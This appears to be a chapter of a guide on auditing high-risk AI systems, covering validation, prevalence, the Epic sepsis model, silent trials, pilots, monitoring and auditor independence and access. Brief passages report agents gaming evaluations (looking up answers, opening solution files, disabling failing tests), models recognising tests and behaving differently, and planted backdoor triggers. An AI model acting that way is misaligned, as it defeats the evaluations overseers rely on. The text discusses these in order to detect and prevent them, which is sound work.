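Human answer keys can be wrong too. Princeton researchers found grading errors in τ-bench, a benchmark of customer service tasks. An agent that confidently solved a task could be marked wrong and so look overconfident. When they used only tasks that someone had checked, almost every agent scored better at predicting its own success.

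#### Agents that use tools

An agent can take actions as well as write text. If the hiring software can search the web, look up licences and email applicants, the auditor needs to check those actions as well as its final decision. An agent might correctly reject an applicant but send her address to someone else. Researchers at Princeton therefore had a language model check full records of agents' actions against rules set in advance. On τ-bench, the most common violations were incorrect charges and refunds, which the final accuracy scores would not have revealed.

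Tools also give agents new ways to get a high score without doing the task. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science lists examples such as finding the answers online, opening solution files left in the test environment and disabling tests that would fail. It recommends isolating the environment, turning off internet access where it isn't essential and reading the records of what the agent did. Software can scan the records for cheating, provided people check a sample of its results.

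Turning off the internet could make a test less realistic. If the hiring agent normally looks up licences on a public register, the auditor can build a copy of the register for the agent to use. The auditor should also restore the whole environment before each run. Otherwise an email or file left over from one run may affect the next, and the runs will no longer be independent.

### When a model may know that it is under test

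Recent models often consider that they may be under test. According to the International Network, a model may behave differently when something in the input suggests a test, and models may recognise a test without mentioning it in their output. An auditor who finds no mention of testing in the records therefore can't rule out that the model recognised the test and behaved differently because of it.

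This weakens the inference from test results to ordinary use, which assumes that the system treats the same case the same way in both. If the hiring agent follows its rules more carefully when it suspects a test, 300 runs without a violation support a 1% upper bound on the violation rate only for runs that look like tests. With 3,000 such runs, the bound would fall to 0.1%, but it would still apply only to runs that look like tests.

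Auditors can make a test less obvious by using realistic names, ordinary spelling mistakes and complete application files instead of neat exam questions. They should also report any signs that the model identified a run as a possible test, and compare its behaviour in those runs with the rest. Similar violation rates in the two groups are somewhat reassuring, though the model may have identified other runs as possible tests without showing it in its output. Records of the agent's ordinary work provide a more direct comparison, if the auditor can get them.

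## Validating the system in its real conditions of use

In the auditor's new test, version 2.0 of the X-ray tool flagged 176 of 200 collapsed lungs, or 88%. But the hospital bought the tool so that doctors would treat collapsed lungs sooner. Validation therefore also has to cover the other things that affect how soon patients are treated: how many false alarms the tool produces in this hospital, whether staff act on the alerts, and how quickly a patient can get treatment once they do.

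### Why a good test result may not carry over

A result has *external validity* if it also holds for people, places and conditions outside the study. The X-ray tool could do worse in a new hospital because the patients are older or sicker, or because the scanners produce grainier images. It could also detect collapsed lungs just as well but be less useful, for example if only one doctor is on duty at night. *TRIAGE*, a framework for assessing medical AI, lists time pressure, interruptions and incomplete patient information among the reasons offline tests can substantially overestimate reliability in practice.

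People also adapt to a system. *Discretion in the Loop* (2025), on software that supports university advisers, notes that a rise in false positives might change how much people rely on a tool. Researchers sometimes study such reactions by recruiting people online to act as decision-makers, but these participants lack professionals' knowledge and don't work under the same institutional pressures.

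### How prevalence changes the meaning of an alert

*Prevalence* is the share of cases that are positive, here the share of X-rays that show a collapsed lung. Suppose the tool flags 88% of collapsed lungs (its *sensitivity*) and leaves 95% of the other images unflagged (its *specificity*). One hospital uses it only on patients with chest injuries, one in ten of whom has a collapsed lung. Another uses it on every chest X-ray, and one in a hundred of those shows a collapsed lung.

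| Per 10,000 X-rays | One in ten positive | One in a hundred positive |
|---|---|---|
| Collapsed lungs | 1,000 | 100 |
| Correct alerts | 880 | 88 |
| False alarms | 450 | 495 |
| Share of alerts that are correct | 66% | 15% |

The last row is the *positive predictive value*. With sensitivity s, specificity c and prevalence p, it is

sp / (sp + (1 − c)(1 − p))

The tool is equally accurate in both hospitals, but most of its alerts in the second will be wrong. For 66% of alerts to be correct there, as in the first hospital, the tool would need a specificity of about 99.5%.

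Test sets often contain a far higher proportion of positive cases than a hospital sees, because evaluators need enough of them to measure sensitivity. In a set of 500 images, 200 of which show a collapsed lung, 92% of this tool's alerts would be correct. An auditor who finds such a figure in a provider's file should recalculate it for the prevalence at the deployer's hospital. The recalculation assumes that sensitivity and specificity stay the same, which they may not. For instance, a hospital that X-rays more people with mild symptoms will probably find more small collapses, which are harder to see. The auditor needs evidence from the hospital to check whether the assumption holds.

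### External data and the Epic sepsis model

There are four main ways to get evidence closer to real use. They are listed here roughly in order of strength and cost.

| Method | What the evaluators do | What they can establish |
|---|---|---|
| External data | Run the system on records from places that did not supply its development data | Whether its accuracy holds elsewhere |
| Silent running | Run it on live cases but hide the output from staff | Whether it works, and how accurately, in this setting |
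| Supervised pilot | Let staff use it on a limited scale, with close checks and a way to stop | Whether people can work with it, and what goes wrong |
| Trial | Compare outcomes with and without the system | Whether it changes decisions and results |

The best-known example of the first method concerns sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection that doctors need to treat early. In 2018, Epic Systems, a large US supplier of electronic health records, released a model that scores each patient's risk of sepsis every 15 minutes. Hundreds of hospitals installed it, although no one outside the company had adequately evaluated it.

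Wong, Otles and colleagues (2021), in *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, examined the scores that Epic's model gave 27,697 patients at the University of Michigan's health system. The patients had 38,455 hospital stays between December 2018 and October 2019, and sepsis occurred in 2,552 (7%) of those stays. The researchers measured the *area under the curve* (AUC), the chance that a model gives a higher score to a randomly chosen patient with sepsis than to one without it. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5. Epic had reported 0.76 to 0.83, but the researchers found 0.63.

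At the alert threshold studied, the model flagged 18% of all hospital stays and still missed 1,709 (67%) of the patients with sepsis. Only about 12% of its alerts were correct. It identified just 183 patients with sepsis who had not received antibiotics in time, the group an alert could have helped most.

Much of the gap between the two AUCs came from how each analysis defined success. According to the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, Epic identified sepsis from billing codes and dated its onset to when a clinician intervened. A model can score well on that basis by detecting that doctors are already worried. The Michigan team used a definition closer to the US government's and excluded scores produced after a clinician had intervened. Karandeep Singh, one of the researchers, said that Epic's analysis was not wrong but that its definition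 of sepsis was imprecise and not the clinically meaningful one. Epic replied that a higher threshold would suit attending physicians and nurses, as Healthcare IT News reported in *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power*. That would have reduced false alarms, but the model would have missed even more cases.

The Michigan study covered a single health system, and results elsewhere varied widely. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* reports that external studies of the first version found AUCs from 0.47, which is worse than guessing, to 0.83. One external validation, whether its result is good or bad, is therefore weak evidence of how the system will perform at another hospital.

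In 2022 Epic released a second version of its sepsis model, which each hospital can train on its own data. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) evaluated this version on 227,091 patient encounters at four US health systems, after each had put it into use. It performed clearly better than the old version, with an AUC of 0.82 to 0.92, compared with 0.65 to 0.84 for the old version on the same patients. But when the threshold was set to catch 60% of cases, only 13% to 26% of flagged patients had sepsis. That threshold also varied, from a score of 14 at one site to 37 at another, so a hospital that copied another's threshold could get very different results.

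The 60% also leaves out some patients. Epic advises hospitals not to rely on scores from the first hour if the patient has no blood count yet, so the researchers excluded people who already met the criteria for sepsis by then. They made up 30% of all sepsis cases at Michigan, so the model gave a usable early warning for only about 42% of the total. How many patients go without a usable warning for this reason depends partly on how fast the hospital's laboratory works, which no test of the model would measure.

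The system was also already in use, which made it harder to validate. The study counted a patient as having sepsis only if doctors had ordered cultures and antibiotics, but an alert may prompt a doctor to order both, which would make the alert look correct. Wong and colleagues found no significant change in sepsis rates after the switch to the new version. This is reassuring, but all four sites had already been using alerts from the old version. The researchers would have preferred to run both versions silently, but the hospitals depended on the alerts.

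### Silent running

In silent running, also called shadow mode, the system processes live cases while staff work as before and never see its output. The results therefore exclude any effect of its alerts on doctors' behaviour. Evaluators can also find practical faults, such as slow processing or images in a format the software cannot read.

*Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* (Dutta, McMurry and colleagues, 2026) reports a silent trial of the second version of Epic's sepsis model in the nine hospitals of Mass General Brigham, a health system in Massachusetts. Over nearly six months in 2024, the model scored patients in 198,494 encounters. The same scores had AUCs of 0.85, 0.89 and 0.94 under three established definitions of sepsis. The choice of definition made almost as much difference as the choice of hospital had in the four-site study. An auditor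 who sees only "AUC 0.94" needs to ask which patients counted as positive.

Under the definition of sepsis that the hospitals had used to train the model, a threshold that caught 82% of cases would have required staff to assess about nine patients to find one with sepsis. The AUC was 0.95 among emergency patients whom triage staff considered less urgent, but only 0.74 among those who needed immediate attention. When the researchers kept only the scores from before a doctor had ordered a lactate test, an early sign that the doctor suspected sepsis, the AUC fell from 0.89 to 0.75. The hospitals learned that the model was weaker where doctors most needed help before they decided whether to switch on the alerts.

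Silent running can be slow. If the hospital with the X-ray tool takes 3,000 chest X-rays a month and 1% show a collapsed lung, it will see about 30 cases a month. It would need 545 cases, as calculated in the previous section, to show that a tool with a measured rate of 88% reaches 85%. Collecting them would take about a year and a half. The false alarm rate is much quicker to measure, because the other 2,970 images each month count towards it.

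The quality of silent trials also varies. *A scoping review of silent trials for medical artificial intelligence* found 75 trials published between 2015 and 2025. Nearly all reported technical measures such as the AUC, but far fewer checked the system's outputs against the patients' actual conditions in that setting. No formal guidelines exist for these trials. In Adelaide University's *Calls for global guidelines for safer AI use in medicine* (2026), Lana Tikhomirov, one of the reviewers, said that some used measures that "weren't clinically useful". An auditor should therefore ask who decided the correct answers used to judge the system, and whether those people could see its output.

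*High Time for Pathology AI* notes that even a well-run silent trial cannot establish that the system saves time or changes decisions, because nobody acts on the output during the trial.

### Supervised pilots

A pilot exposes real people to the system's mistakes, so it should be small, and the organisation should decide in advance under what conditions to stop it. In Amsterdam, a pilot of a system for checking welfare applications revealed problems after earlier checks had gone well.

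The city built a model to select applications for investigation. According to Lighthouse Reports, an investigative newsroom that analysed the model with the city's cooperation, officials wanted fewer investigations, a higher share of justified ones, and no bias against vulnerable groups. They first ran the model on recent applications and had experts re-examine the ones it flagged, without consequences for the applicants. People with a non-Western nationality were almost twice as likely to be wrongly flagged as people with a Western one. After the city reweighted the training data, most of that gap disappeared.

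From June to August 2023, the city used the adjusted model on all incoming applications. The bias returned in the opposite direction, and Dutch applicants were now more likely than others to be wrongly flagged. Women were 22% more likely to be wrongly flagged than men. Investigations mostly increased, while the chance that an investigation was justified barely changed. The city shelved the project that November.

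A difference in prevalence probably explains some of this. More than half of the cases in the training data were worth investigating, while the city's ordinary process flagged only about 7% of recipients. Lighthouse Reports suspects that the threshold was therefore too low, which the city could have fixed easily, but could not find a clear reason for the reversed bias. The pilot's results were also harder to interpret because the model had completely replaced the caseworkers' selection, so there were no current caseworker decisions to compare it with. The city could have made that comparison if it had left a random share of applications to the old process.

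The evidence is limited because privacy law required Lighthouse Reports to rely on totals the city calculated, and the city could not fully reproduce some of its own earlier results. Even so, the pilot served its purpose by exposing a failure within three months, although some applicants went through unjustified investigations first.

### Trials of people working with the system

To find out whether a system improves results, evaluators have to compare results with and without it. A before-and-after comparison is cheaper than a randomised one. But if the average wait for treatment falls from 90 minutes to 60 after the hospital installs the X-ray tool, the tool may have caused the drop, or the two doctors the hospital hired that month may have. Randomly assigning people to use the system or not deals with this problem because other changes then affect both groups alike.

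*AI-based chest X-ray prioritization in the lung cancer diagnostic pathway* (Woznitza, Smith and colleagues, 2026) describes a trial covering 93,326 X-rays in five English hospital trusts. On randomly chosen days, software moved suspicious chest X-rays to the front of the queue for a radiologist. *Implementing AI innovation in radiology departments in the English NHS* reports that earlier studies had found the software had high sensitivity and specificity.

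The software cut the median time to an X-ray report from 47 hours to 34. But patients waited a median of 53 days for a CT scan with or without it, and the median time to a lung cancer diagnosis was 44 days with it and 46 without, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The researchers think the hospitals lacked the capacity to report X-rays immediately and arrange the next tests. In an earlier study by some of the same team, radiographers read the X-rays at once and sent patients for a scan the same day, which cut the median time to diagnosis from 63 days to 32. The queue for X-ray reports was apparently not the main bottleneck. Radiologists had the AI's findings in both groups, so the trial tested only the reordering of the queue, and the findings might still help in other ways.

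In child protection, *Better Together?* (Grimon and Mills, 2025) found a benefit that an accuracy test would not have predicted. In a large Colorado county, teams of social workers decide which reports of abuse or neglect to investigate. A tool used each family's history with child services to score, from 1 to 20, the risk that the authorities would place the child in foster care within two years. The researchers randomly chose which households' scores the teams could see. A household that was reported again stayed in its group, so the control group remained a fair comparison throughout the 17-month trial.

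The trial included 4,681 children. Grimon and Mills measured harm with hospital records instead of the agency's own decisions, which the tool might have influenced. Children in the group with scores had 21% fewer hospital admissions for injuries. This result alone is only suggestive, because chance would produce a difference at least this large about 7% of the time if the tool had no effect. An index combining six kinds of hospital visit also improved, as did each of the six. For the index, the corresponding probability was just under 5%, although the researchers had not specified in advance how they would combine the six. When a fault made the scores temporarily unavailable for some families, those children did no better than the control group, which makes a real effect more plausible.

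The teams investigated the same share of families overall with the scores as without them, and no larger share of high-scoring families, so they were not simply following the scores. Their notes suggest that the summary of a family's past left them freer to consider the current allegation and what had changed. A county that automatically investigated every family above a certain score could not rely on this result, because it would have removed the teams' judgement, which seems to have produced the benefit. A county where social workers decide alone rather than in teams could not be sure of the same benefit either.

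A trial result also depends on the system's settings, such as the threshold for a positive prediction. *Evaluating Prediction-based Interventions with Human Decision Makers In Mind* (2025) models judges who can handle only a limited number of positive predictions, and finds that changing the threshold changes the measured effect on their decisions. If the X-ray tool does well in a trial with ten alerts a night, the hospital cannot assume it would do well with forty.

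Such trials are still rare. Abulibdeh and colleagues analysed the 1,357 AI medical devices that the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had authorised by December 2025. They could link only 2.5% to registered prospective trials, as HealthDay reported in *Huge gap exists between regulatory authorization, clinical validation of AI medical devices* (2026), and found only three tested on patient outcomes. An auditor should not accept an AUC as proof of a provider's claim that its product saves lives, although it would be excessive to demand a randomised trial of every minor tool.

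### What device recalls suggest about missing validation

If validation before release prevents failures, products without it should fail more often. Lee, Kramer and colleagues (2025), in *Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices*, looked for this pattern in 950 FDA-cleared devices. By November 2024, 60 of them had been recalled, in 182 separate recalls, most often for diagnostic or measurement errors. 43% of the recalls came within a year of clearance, roughly double the rate for all devices that reached the market by the same route.

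Devices without reported clinical validation had 2.8 times the odds of a recall, after adjustment for company type, medical specialty and clearance period. For example, if 4% of devices with reported validation had a recall, an odds ratio of 2.8 would mean that about 10% of the others did. The 95% confidence interval is 1.6 to 4.7, so chance is an unlikely explanation.

There may be other explanations. The researchers relied on public summaries, which could omit validation that a company had done. Publicly traded companies made 53% of the devices but accounted for 92% of the recalls. Lee and colleagues suggest that investors may press these companies to launch early, but the companies' products may also have more users to notice faults.

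A later study, *Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* (Ren, Zheng and colleagues, 2026), found a weaker link. It examined 903 devices, of which manufacturers had recalled 43. They had recalled 7.8% of devices without a clinical study and 2.6% of devices with one. A statistical model that also accounted for other features, such as reported safety problems and whether the product included hardware, estimated a typical device's risk of recall within a year at 4.9% without a study and 3.7% with one. The ranges around these two estimates overlapped almost entirely. Together, the two studies make it plausible that validation prevents some recalls, but they do not establish how many.

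Problems with how people used a device were more strongly associated with recalls in Ren and colleagues' model, though this estimate was also imprecise. A company cannot find all such problems before release, because some appear only when many people use the product in unexpected ways.

### Monitoring as continued validation

Patients, equipment and habits change after a validation study, and a gradual change that makes the study's results less applicable is called *drift*. Monitoring continues validation by checking whether those results still hold. *Conformity Assessments and Post-market Monitoring* (Mökander, Axente and colleagues, 2021) treats the monitoring plans in the draft AI Act as a form of auditing.

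The hospital can count alerts, missing images and X-rays from each scanner every day without knowing which patients had a collapsed lung. The detection rate takes longer to measure because radiologists need to check images that produced no alert, as well as those that did, to establish which patients the tool missed.

The hospital should also decide in advance which results require action. A simple rule would be to investigate whenever the monthly detection rate falls below 85%. But with 30 cases a month, a tool whose true rate is still 88% would fall below 85% in about 29% of months by chance. Staff would soon stop taking the warning seriously. If the hospital used the last six months instead, with about 180 cases, the figure would be about 9%, though it would notice a real decline later. A combination of signals works better:

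| Signal | Threshold | Action |
|---|---|---|
| Alerts per month, normally about 175 | Below 150 or above 200 | Check scanners, settings and patient mix within a week |
| Detection rate over six months | Below 85% | Review the missed cases and repeat the validation |
| Alerts that reach no doctor | Any | Switch to the backup number and find the fault |
| Serious harm after a missed case | Any | Review it the same day and decide whether to suspend the tool |

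The limits of 150 and 200 cover most of the variation that chance would produce at a specificity of 95%. The hospital also needs the slower check because these limits would not reveal every problem. If the tool began to miss half of all collapsed lungs, for example, it would send only about 11 fewer alerts a month.

Incident reports can reveal faults that nobody thought to measure, such as alerts for the wrong patient. In Ren and colleagues' study, devices that appeared only in safety notices on European regulators' websites had about four times the recall risk of devices with no reported problems, though the estimate was very uncertain. But 22 of the 43 recalled devices appeared neither in those notices nor in the FDA's database of incident reports. A lack of reports is poor evidence that a device is safe, because staff may not have noticed a problem or known where to report it.

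Successful alerts can also distort the data. If an alert leads doctors to treat an infection early, the patient may never develop sepsis, and the correct warning will look like a false alarm. It can help to compare the results with those from the silent trial or to withhold alerts for a small random group of patients, though withholding alerts is hard to justify when they may save lives. Wong and colleagues note that there is no standard solution for changes in clinicians' behaviour. *Clinical AI Beyond Development*, a review of deployed medical AI, found few direct studies of how organisations monitor, adapt or retire models, despite many calls for clear ownership, feedback channels and retirement plans.

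#### Changes that void an earlier result

When a change happens on a known date, the hospital should not wait for monitoring to detect its effects. Few such changes invalidate all earlier results, so the auditor can check whether each one depended on the part that changed.

| Change | Results that no longer hold | What to repeat |
|---|---|---|
| The provider retrains the model | Detection and false alarm rates, including those for subgroups | Accuracy tests, then silent running |
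| The hospital changes the alert cutoff | Detection and false alarm rates, and how staff respond | Recalculation from stored scores, then a short pilot |
| The hospital buys new scanners | Accuracy on images from those scanners | Silent running on the new images |
| The hospital starts using the tool on all patients | The share of alerts that are correct, and probably accuracy | Silent running on the added patients |
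| Alerts go to nurses instead of doctors | Response times and any benefit to patients | A pilot, and a trial if the hospital still claims the benefit |

Only the first of these changes alters the model. An auditor who looks only for new model versions would miss the other four, and the hospital could make all of them without telling the provider. A supplier can also make a change that the deployer doesn't see. If hiring software sends applications to a language model on another company's servers, an update there could alter the decisions even if neither the employer nor the software firm has changed anything. The employer can guard against this by requiring a fixed model version where one is available. It can also run the same test applications through the software every week and investigate if the results vary more than usual.

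## Who carries out the audit and what access they get

To check version 2.0 of the X-ray tool, the auditor needed the company's test images, its release records, time with its engineers and the hospital's settings. The company would show its own staff all its records, and an outside firm under contract some of them. It could ignore a researcher who emailed to ask for them. The choice of auditor therefore affects what an audit can find, as well as how far a reader can trust it.

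### Four kinds of auditor

| Auditor | Knowledge | Access | Independence | Power to publish |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The company's own team | Knows the system and its history best | Almost everything | Weak, because it answers to the company's managers | Usually none without their consent |
| An outside firm the company pays | Knows other methods and other companies | What the contract allows | Varies with the contract and the hope of more work | What the contract allows |
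| A public authority | Varies, as specialists are hard to recruit | Voluntary agreements or legal powers | Independent of the company, though not always of politics | Considerable, within the limits of confidentiality |
| An uninvited researcher | Often expert in one kind of harm | What the public or a customer can see | Strong | Free, but with some legal risk |

An internal team can find problems early, while they are still cheap to fix, but it works for managers who usually want to release the product. *Frontier AI Auditing* describes pressure on safety teams at AI companies to narrow their checks or approve a release early to meet a deadline, and argues that internal audit alone is too dependent to give outsiders credible assurance. Rumman Chowdhury of Humane Intelligence similarly complained, in a keynote summarised in Stanford HAI's *Strengthening AI Accountability Through Better Third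 Party Evaluations*, that "companies write their own tests and they grade themselves".

An outside firm knows the product less well than the company's own staff, but it can apply different methods and compare the company with others. The Frontier Model Forum (2025) notes that developers sometimes bring in outsiders for specialist knowledge or extra capacity during busy periods of testing, rather than mainly to check the developer's safety claims. A company could truthfully mention "third-party assessors" in either case, so readers need to know what it hired them to do.

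The contract usually settles what the audit firm may publish, and outsiders rarely get to see it. It may even stop the firm from sharing findings with the authorities. *The RAISE Act Still Lacks A Meaningful Third-Party Assessment Regime*, about New York's law on frontier AI, argues that confidentiality agreements should not be able to stop regulators from seeing an assessor's findings. The same rule would make sense for high-risk systems. The X-ray company may have good reasons to keep a security weakness from the public, but it has hardly any reason to hide it from a regulator.

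Two public bodies, the UK's AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, have tested leading models before release and found safety problems that the developers then fixed. Both relied on the companies' cooperation, whereas the EU's notified bodies, which carry out some compulsory assessments, have legal rights of access. *Frontier AI Auditing* argues that most governments struggle to keep enough specialists, so private auditors should do most of the auditing, under rules that governments set and enforce. Several of its contributors work for organisations that assess or insure AI systems and could gain from a market for private audits.

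Uninvited researchers can publish without the company's approval, but they may fear being sued or losing their accounts, because a safety test can look like the misuse that the terms of service prohibit. *Frontier AI Auditing* recommends "safe harbours", which are laws or company promises that protect people who test in good faith and disclose weaknesses responsibly. Many software companies already have such policies for security research. A safe harbour would help less with the X-ray tool than with a chatbot, because only hospitals can buy the tool, while anyone can open a chatbot account. Researchers may be able to test hiring software by submitting fictitious résumés, as Bertrand and Mullainathan did to test employers.

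### When the audited company chooses and pays

Suppose the X-ray company pays a firm £100,000 for an annual audit and, if satisfied, is likely to hire it for another five years. Even if the contract guarantees this year's fee whatever the result, the firm could lose £500,000 of future work by reporting a serious fault.

Letting the company choose its auditor can bias the results even if every auditor is honest. Suppose the tool is borderline and each auditor independently has a 50% chance of passing it. If the company can ask three auditors for their likely verdicts before hiring one, there is an 87.5% chance (1 − 0.5³) that at least one would pass it. Readers of the final report would not know that the company had consulted the other two.

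Most proposed remedies are rules about the auditor's interests. In September 2026, after several AI companies called for outside evaluators to work inside them, more than 100 people signed the AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026). It requires that an evaluator keep full editorial control and accept no payment that depends on its findings. AI companies may not own or govern the evaluator, or have other significant business with it.

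*Frontier AI Auditing* also proposes public registers of conflicts and waiting periods for people who move between auditors and the companies they audit. It recommends that audit firms avoid relying on one client for much of their revenue. In other fields, concern often begins when one client provides 10% or 15% of a firm's annual fees. The paper says specialists in frontier AI probably cannot stay below such limits because they have so few potential clients. Firms that audit hiring or medical software have many more, so a strict limit should be more practical for them.

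In *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2*, Bak-Coleman (2026) argues that AEF-1, the AI Evaluator Forum's detailed standard for independent evaluations, still has gaps. He says its employment check misses recent jobs, past consulting and pending job offers, and that it allows donors to have undisclosed stakes in AI companies. He also argues that it can't stop a company from using future access to influence an evaluator. The forum could fix most of these problems by requiring more disclosure. The problem of future access is harder to fix, because a voluntary standard can't force a company to invite a critical evaluator back. A legal right of access would remove much of that pressure.

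Some commitments have no such rules. A White House accord of 29 September 2026 calls on AI developers to bring in outside auditors or evaluators, but Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, points out that it does not define who qualifies or what independence requires. A firm could help design a company's safety controls and then assess them. Desai's objection is sound, although his own firm sells accredited assessments and would benefit from stricter rules.

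Changing who pays would address the conflict more directly. Tech Policy Press' *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General Purpose AI* warns that many assessors are small and so could easily become financially dependent on the companies they assess. The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) proposes a body to provide both funding and accreditation. Insurers, business customers, a fund run by a regulator, or the whole industry through a levy could also pay.

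*Frontier AI Auditing* singles out insurers and regulators as especially promising. An insurer loses money if it underestimates a risk, so it wants an accurate audit. But this incentive works best for harms that lead to claims. A patient may sue over a missed collapsed lung, but a job applicant whom software unfairly rejects will often never find out, so a levy or a regulator's fund looks better for hiring software. There is little evidence on how well any of these models works, and the paper recommends research rather than a particular model.

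### What each level of access allows

*Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell et al., 2024) distinguishes several kinds of access. With *black-box* access, an auditor can only send inputs to a system and study the outputs. With *white-box* access, the auditor can also examine the model's internals, including its weights (the numbers it learned in training) and its activity as it processes an input, and can train the model further. *Grey-box* access covers only some of the internals. *Outside-the-box* access gives the auditor information about how the developer built and deployed the system, such as training data, documentation and internal test results, and can include help from the developer's staff.

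For the X-ray tool, each might lead to different findings:

| Access | A finding it permits | A finding it rules out |
|---|---|---|
| Queries only | The tool misses 12% of collapsed lungs in a new set of images | Which part of the model causes the misses |
| The model's internals | Part of the model responds to a hospital's label in the corner of the image | Only one radiologist labelled half of the training images |
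| Training data, documentation and staff | Only one radiologist labelled half of the training images | How often the tool misses collapsed lungs in new images |

A thorough audit needs access to the model, so that the auditor can run it, and to its documentation, because even an auditor with full access to the model may know nothing about its training data.

**Queries.** A test can prove that a fault exists by producing an example, but there are far too many possible inputs to try them all. Tests can easily miss rare failures, including those that someone has planted in the training data so that an unusual input triggers them.

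**Internals.** Some tests become far more efficient with white-box access. Suppose the auditor wants to know which small changes to an X-ray would make the tool miss a collapsed lung. If f is the model's score and x₁ to x_d are the brightness values of the image's pixels, the *gradient* is

(∂f/∂x₁, …, ∂f/∂x_d)

Each entry gives the effect on the score of making one pixel slightly brighter. With access to the model's internals, software can calculate all the entries at once. With queries only, the auditor could estimate them by changing one pixel at a time, but an image of 1,000 by 1,000 pixels would take about a million queries. If the tool returned only "alert" or "no alert" instead of a score, the auditor would learn nothing from most of those queries. Quicker black-box methods exist, and some are competitive for language models, but Casper and colleagues report that white-box attacks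 are generally stronger and also find different kinds of failure.

The internals can also provide evidence that a fault is absent. Casper and colleagues give the example of an auditor who suspects that a chatbot panders to its users' politics. Queries could produce examples of pandering but could not rule it out. If a second program could not tell from the chatbot's internal activity whether the user was conservative or liberal, that would be stronger evidence that the chatbot does not pander.

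An auditor of hiring software could look for the applicant's sex in the same way. The auditor would have to interpret the result carefully, because the second program may be too weak to find this information, and even if it does, the hiring software may not use the information in its decisions. Casper and colleagues acknowledge that such methods are imperfect.

Access to the company's training data, documentation and staff helps an auditor decide what to test. If the company used an unrepresentative group of people to label its data, the auditor can look for biases those people may have passed on. The company's own test results show which questions are still open. For most high-risk products, this information probably adds more to an audit than access to the model's internals, because many of the faults described so far came from the data, the specification or the way people used the system.

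*Frontier AI Auditing* reports that most outside evaluators of leading AI models still had only black-box access at the end of 2025, though a few government institutes had more. Partnership on AI's *Demand and Incentives for External AI Assurance* also describes barriers to accessing systems and documents. Casper and colleagues conclude that readers can't properly interpret an audit without knowing what access the auditor had, so every report should state it.

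### Secrecy and secure access

Developers worry that an auditor could leak trade secrets or a model that criminals could misuse. The X-ray company's training data also includes patients' records, which privacy law protects. Some companies argue that outsiders don't need deeper access. In 2021 Google told the EU that there would "always be better methods" of verifying performance than direct access to source code, such as input/output auditing. Casper and colleagues call this claim unsubstantiated. Google's claim is reasonable for measuring a detection rate, but much less so for finding out why the rate is low.

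Casper and colleagues describe three kinds of safeguard. Technical safeguards let auditors run white-box tests remotely while the model stays on the developer's servers. For example, the X-ray company could give the auditor a mock model and mock images to write a test with, then run the test on the real model and images. The company would have to restrict the output carefully, because certain combinations of results could let someone reconstruct the model's weights.

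Auditors can also work in a secure room on the developer's premises. The International Atomic Energy Agency similarly sends more than 300 inspectors to nuclear facilities. On-site work is more flexible than remote access but costs more. Contracts and professional rules add legal penalties for leaks, as in financial auditing. Casper and colleagues point out that a developer's own employees may be a greater risk to its secrets than auditors, since rivals regularly try to recruit them.

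*Frontier AI Auditing* recommends secure environments that also protect the auditor, by preventing the company from watching the tests and preparing for them next time. Anthropic and the UK's AI Security Institute have tried evaluation software that keeps each side's material hidden from the other, but only on small systems that were not in commercial use.

Secure access addresses companies' concern about leaks, but they may still refuse an audit because it could reveal poor performance or careless management, leading to bad publicity or legal liability. Secure access does not make companies more willing to take that risk, so access may still depend on a law or a customer requiring it.

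### The four AI Assurance Levels

Readers also need to know how much an auditor accepted without checking, and *Frontier AI Auditing* proposes four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) to indicate this. The cost estimates are very uncertain.

| Level | What it requires | What the auditor still takes on trust | Estimated cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | Weeks to a few months, with queries to several versions of one system and some internal information | Most of what the company says | $300,000–600,000 |
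| AAL-2, moderate | Months at least, with some access to internals, extensive documents, incident records and interviews across departments | That the areas examined are typical and the company is not actively deceiving the auditor | $1 million or more |
| AAL-3, high | Several years, with full access to all models, continuous monitoring and authority to examine anything | That the monitoring works and at least one auditor is honest and competent | Several million dollars a year |
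| AAL-4, very high | Continuous checks by several independent teams, including unannounced inspections and tests of the computer hardware | Very little, mainly that nobody has found an entirely new way to cheat | Several million dollars a year |

The levels differ mainly in whether the auditor can detect deception as well as mistakes. An AAL-1 auditor may find a dangerous ability that shows up in standard tests, but can't tell whether staff follow the documented procedures. At AAL-2, the auditor repeats some of the company's tests, so they may notice if the company published only its best results. An AAL-3 audit should reveal most concealment. AAL-4 is for cases where the auditor has to assume that a well-funded company will cheat if it can. The paper suggests that governments might need this level to verify an agreement between the United States and China.

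An assurance level describes how much confidence to place in an audit's conclusions, not how safe the company is, so an auditor could conclude at AAL-3 that a company's safeguards are very poor.

The paper recommends AAL-1 as the minimum for all frontier AI, and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced companies. It counts a review of an Anthropic risk report by the nonprofit METR among the first AAL-1 audits. In January 2026 it projected that AAL-2 would become practical by the middle of that year, and AAL-3 and AAL-4 possibly during 2027, if companies and others invested enough.

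#### What carries over to high-risk applications

These levels are for companies that develop frontier AI, meaning general-purpose systems no more than a year behind the best. They do not cover the X-ray company or a company that builds hiring software on somebody else's model. The paper expects separate assessments for particular sectors, and says an audit of a company using a frontier model is fully credible only if someone has audited the model too. That requirement seems too strict for a narrow product like hiring software, because an auditor can test the hiring decisions directly. It makes more sense for risks that are hard to see from outside, such as a hidden fault in the model.

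An audit report should state what the auditor accepted without checking, so that a hospital reading it knows how thorough the audit was. A modest audit of the X-ray tool might take three weeks, in which the auditor reads the company's results and runs the tool remotely. In a stronger audit, the auditor would repeat the company's tests, compare the installed model with the tested one and interview staff.

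Audits of smaller companies also benefit from looking beyond the most visible system. If the X-ray company sells three versions of its tool and offers only the newest for audit, a good result is little evidence about the two older versions, which most hospitals may still be using. The paper also recommends that each conclusion list the conditions under which it holds, and that it lapse when one of them changes.

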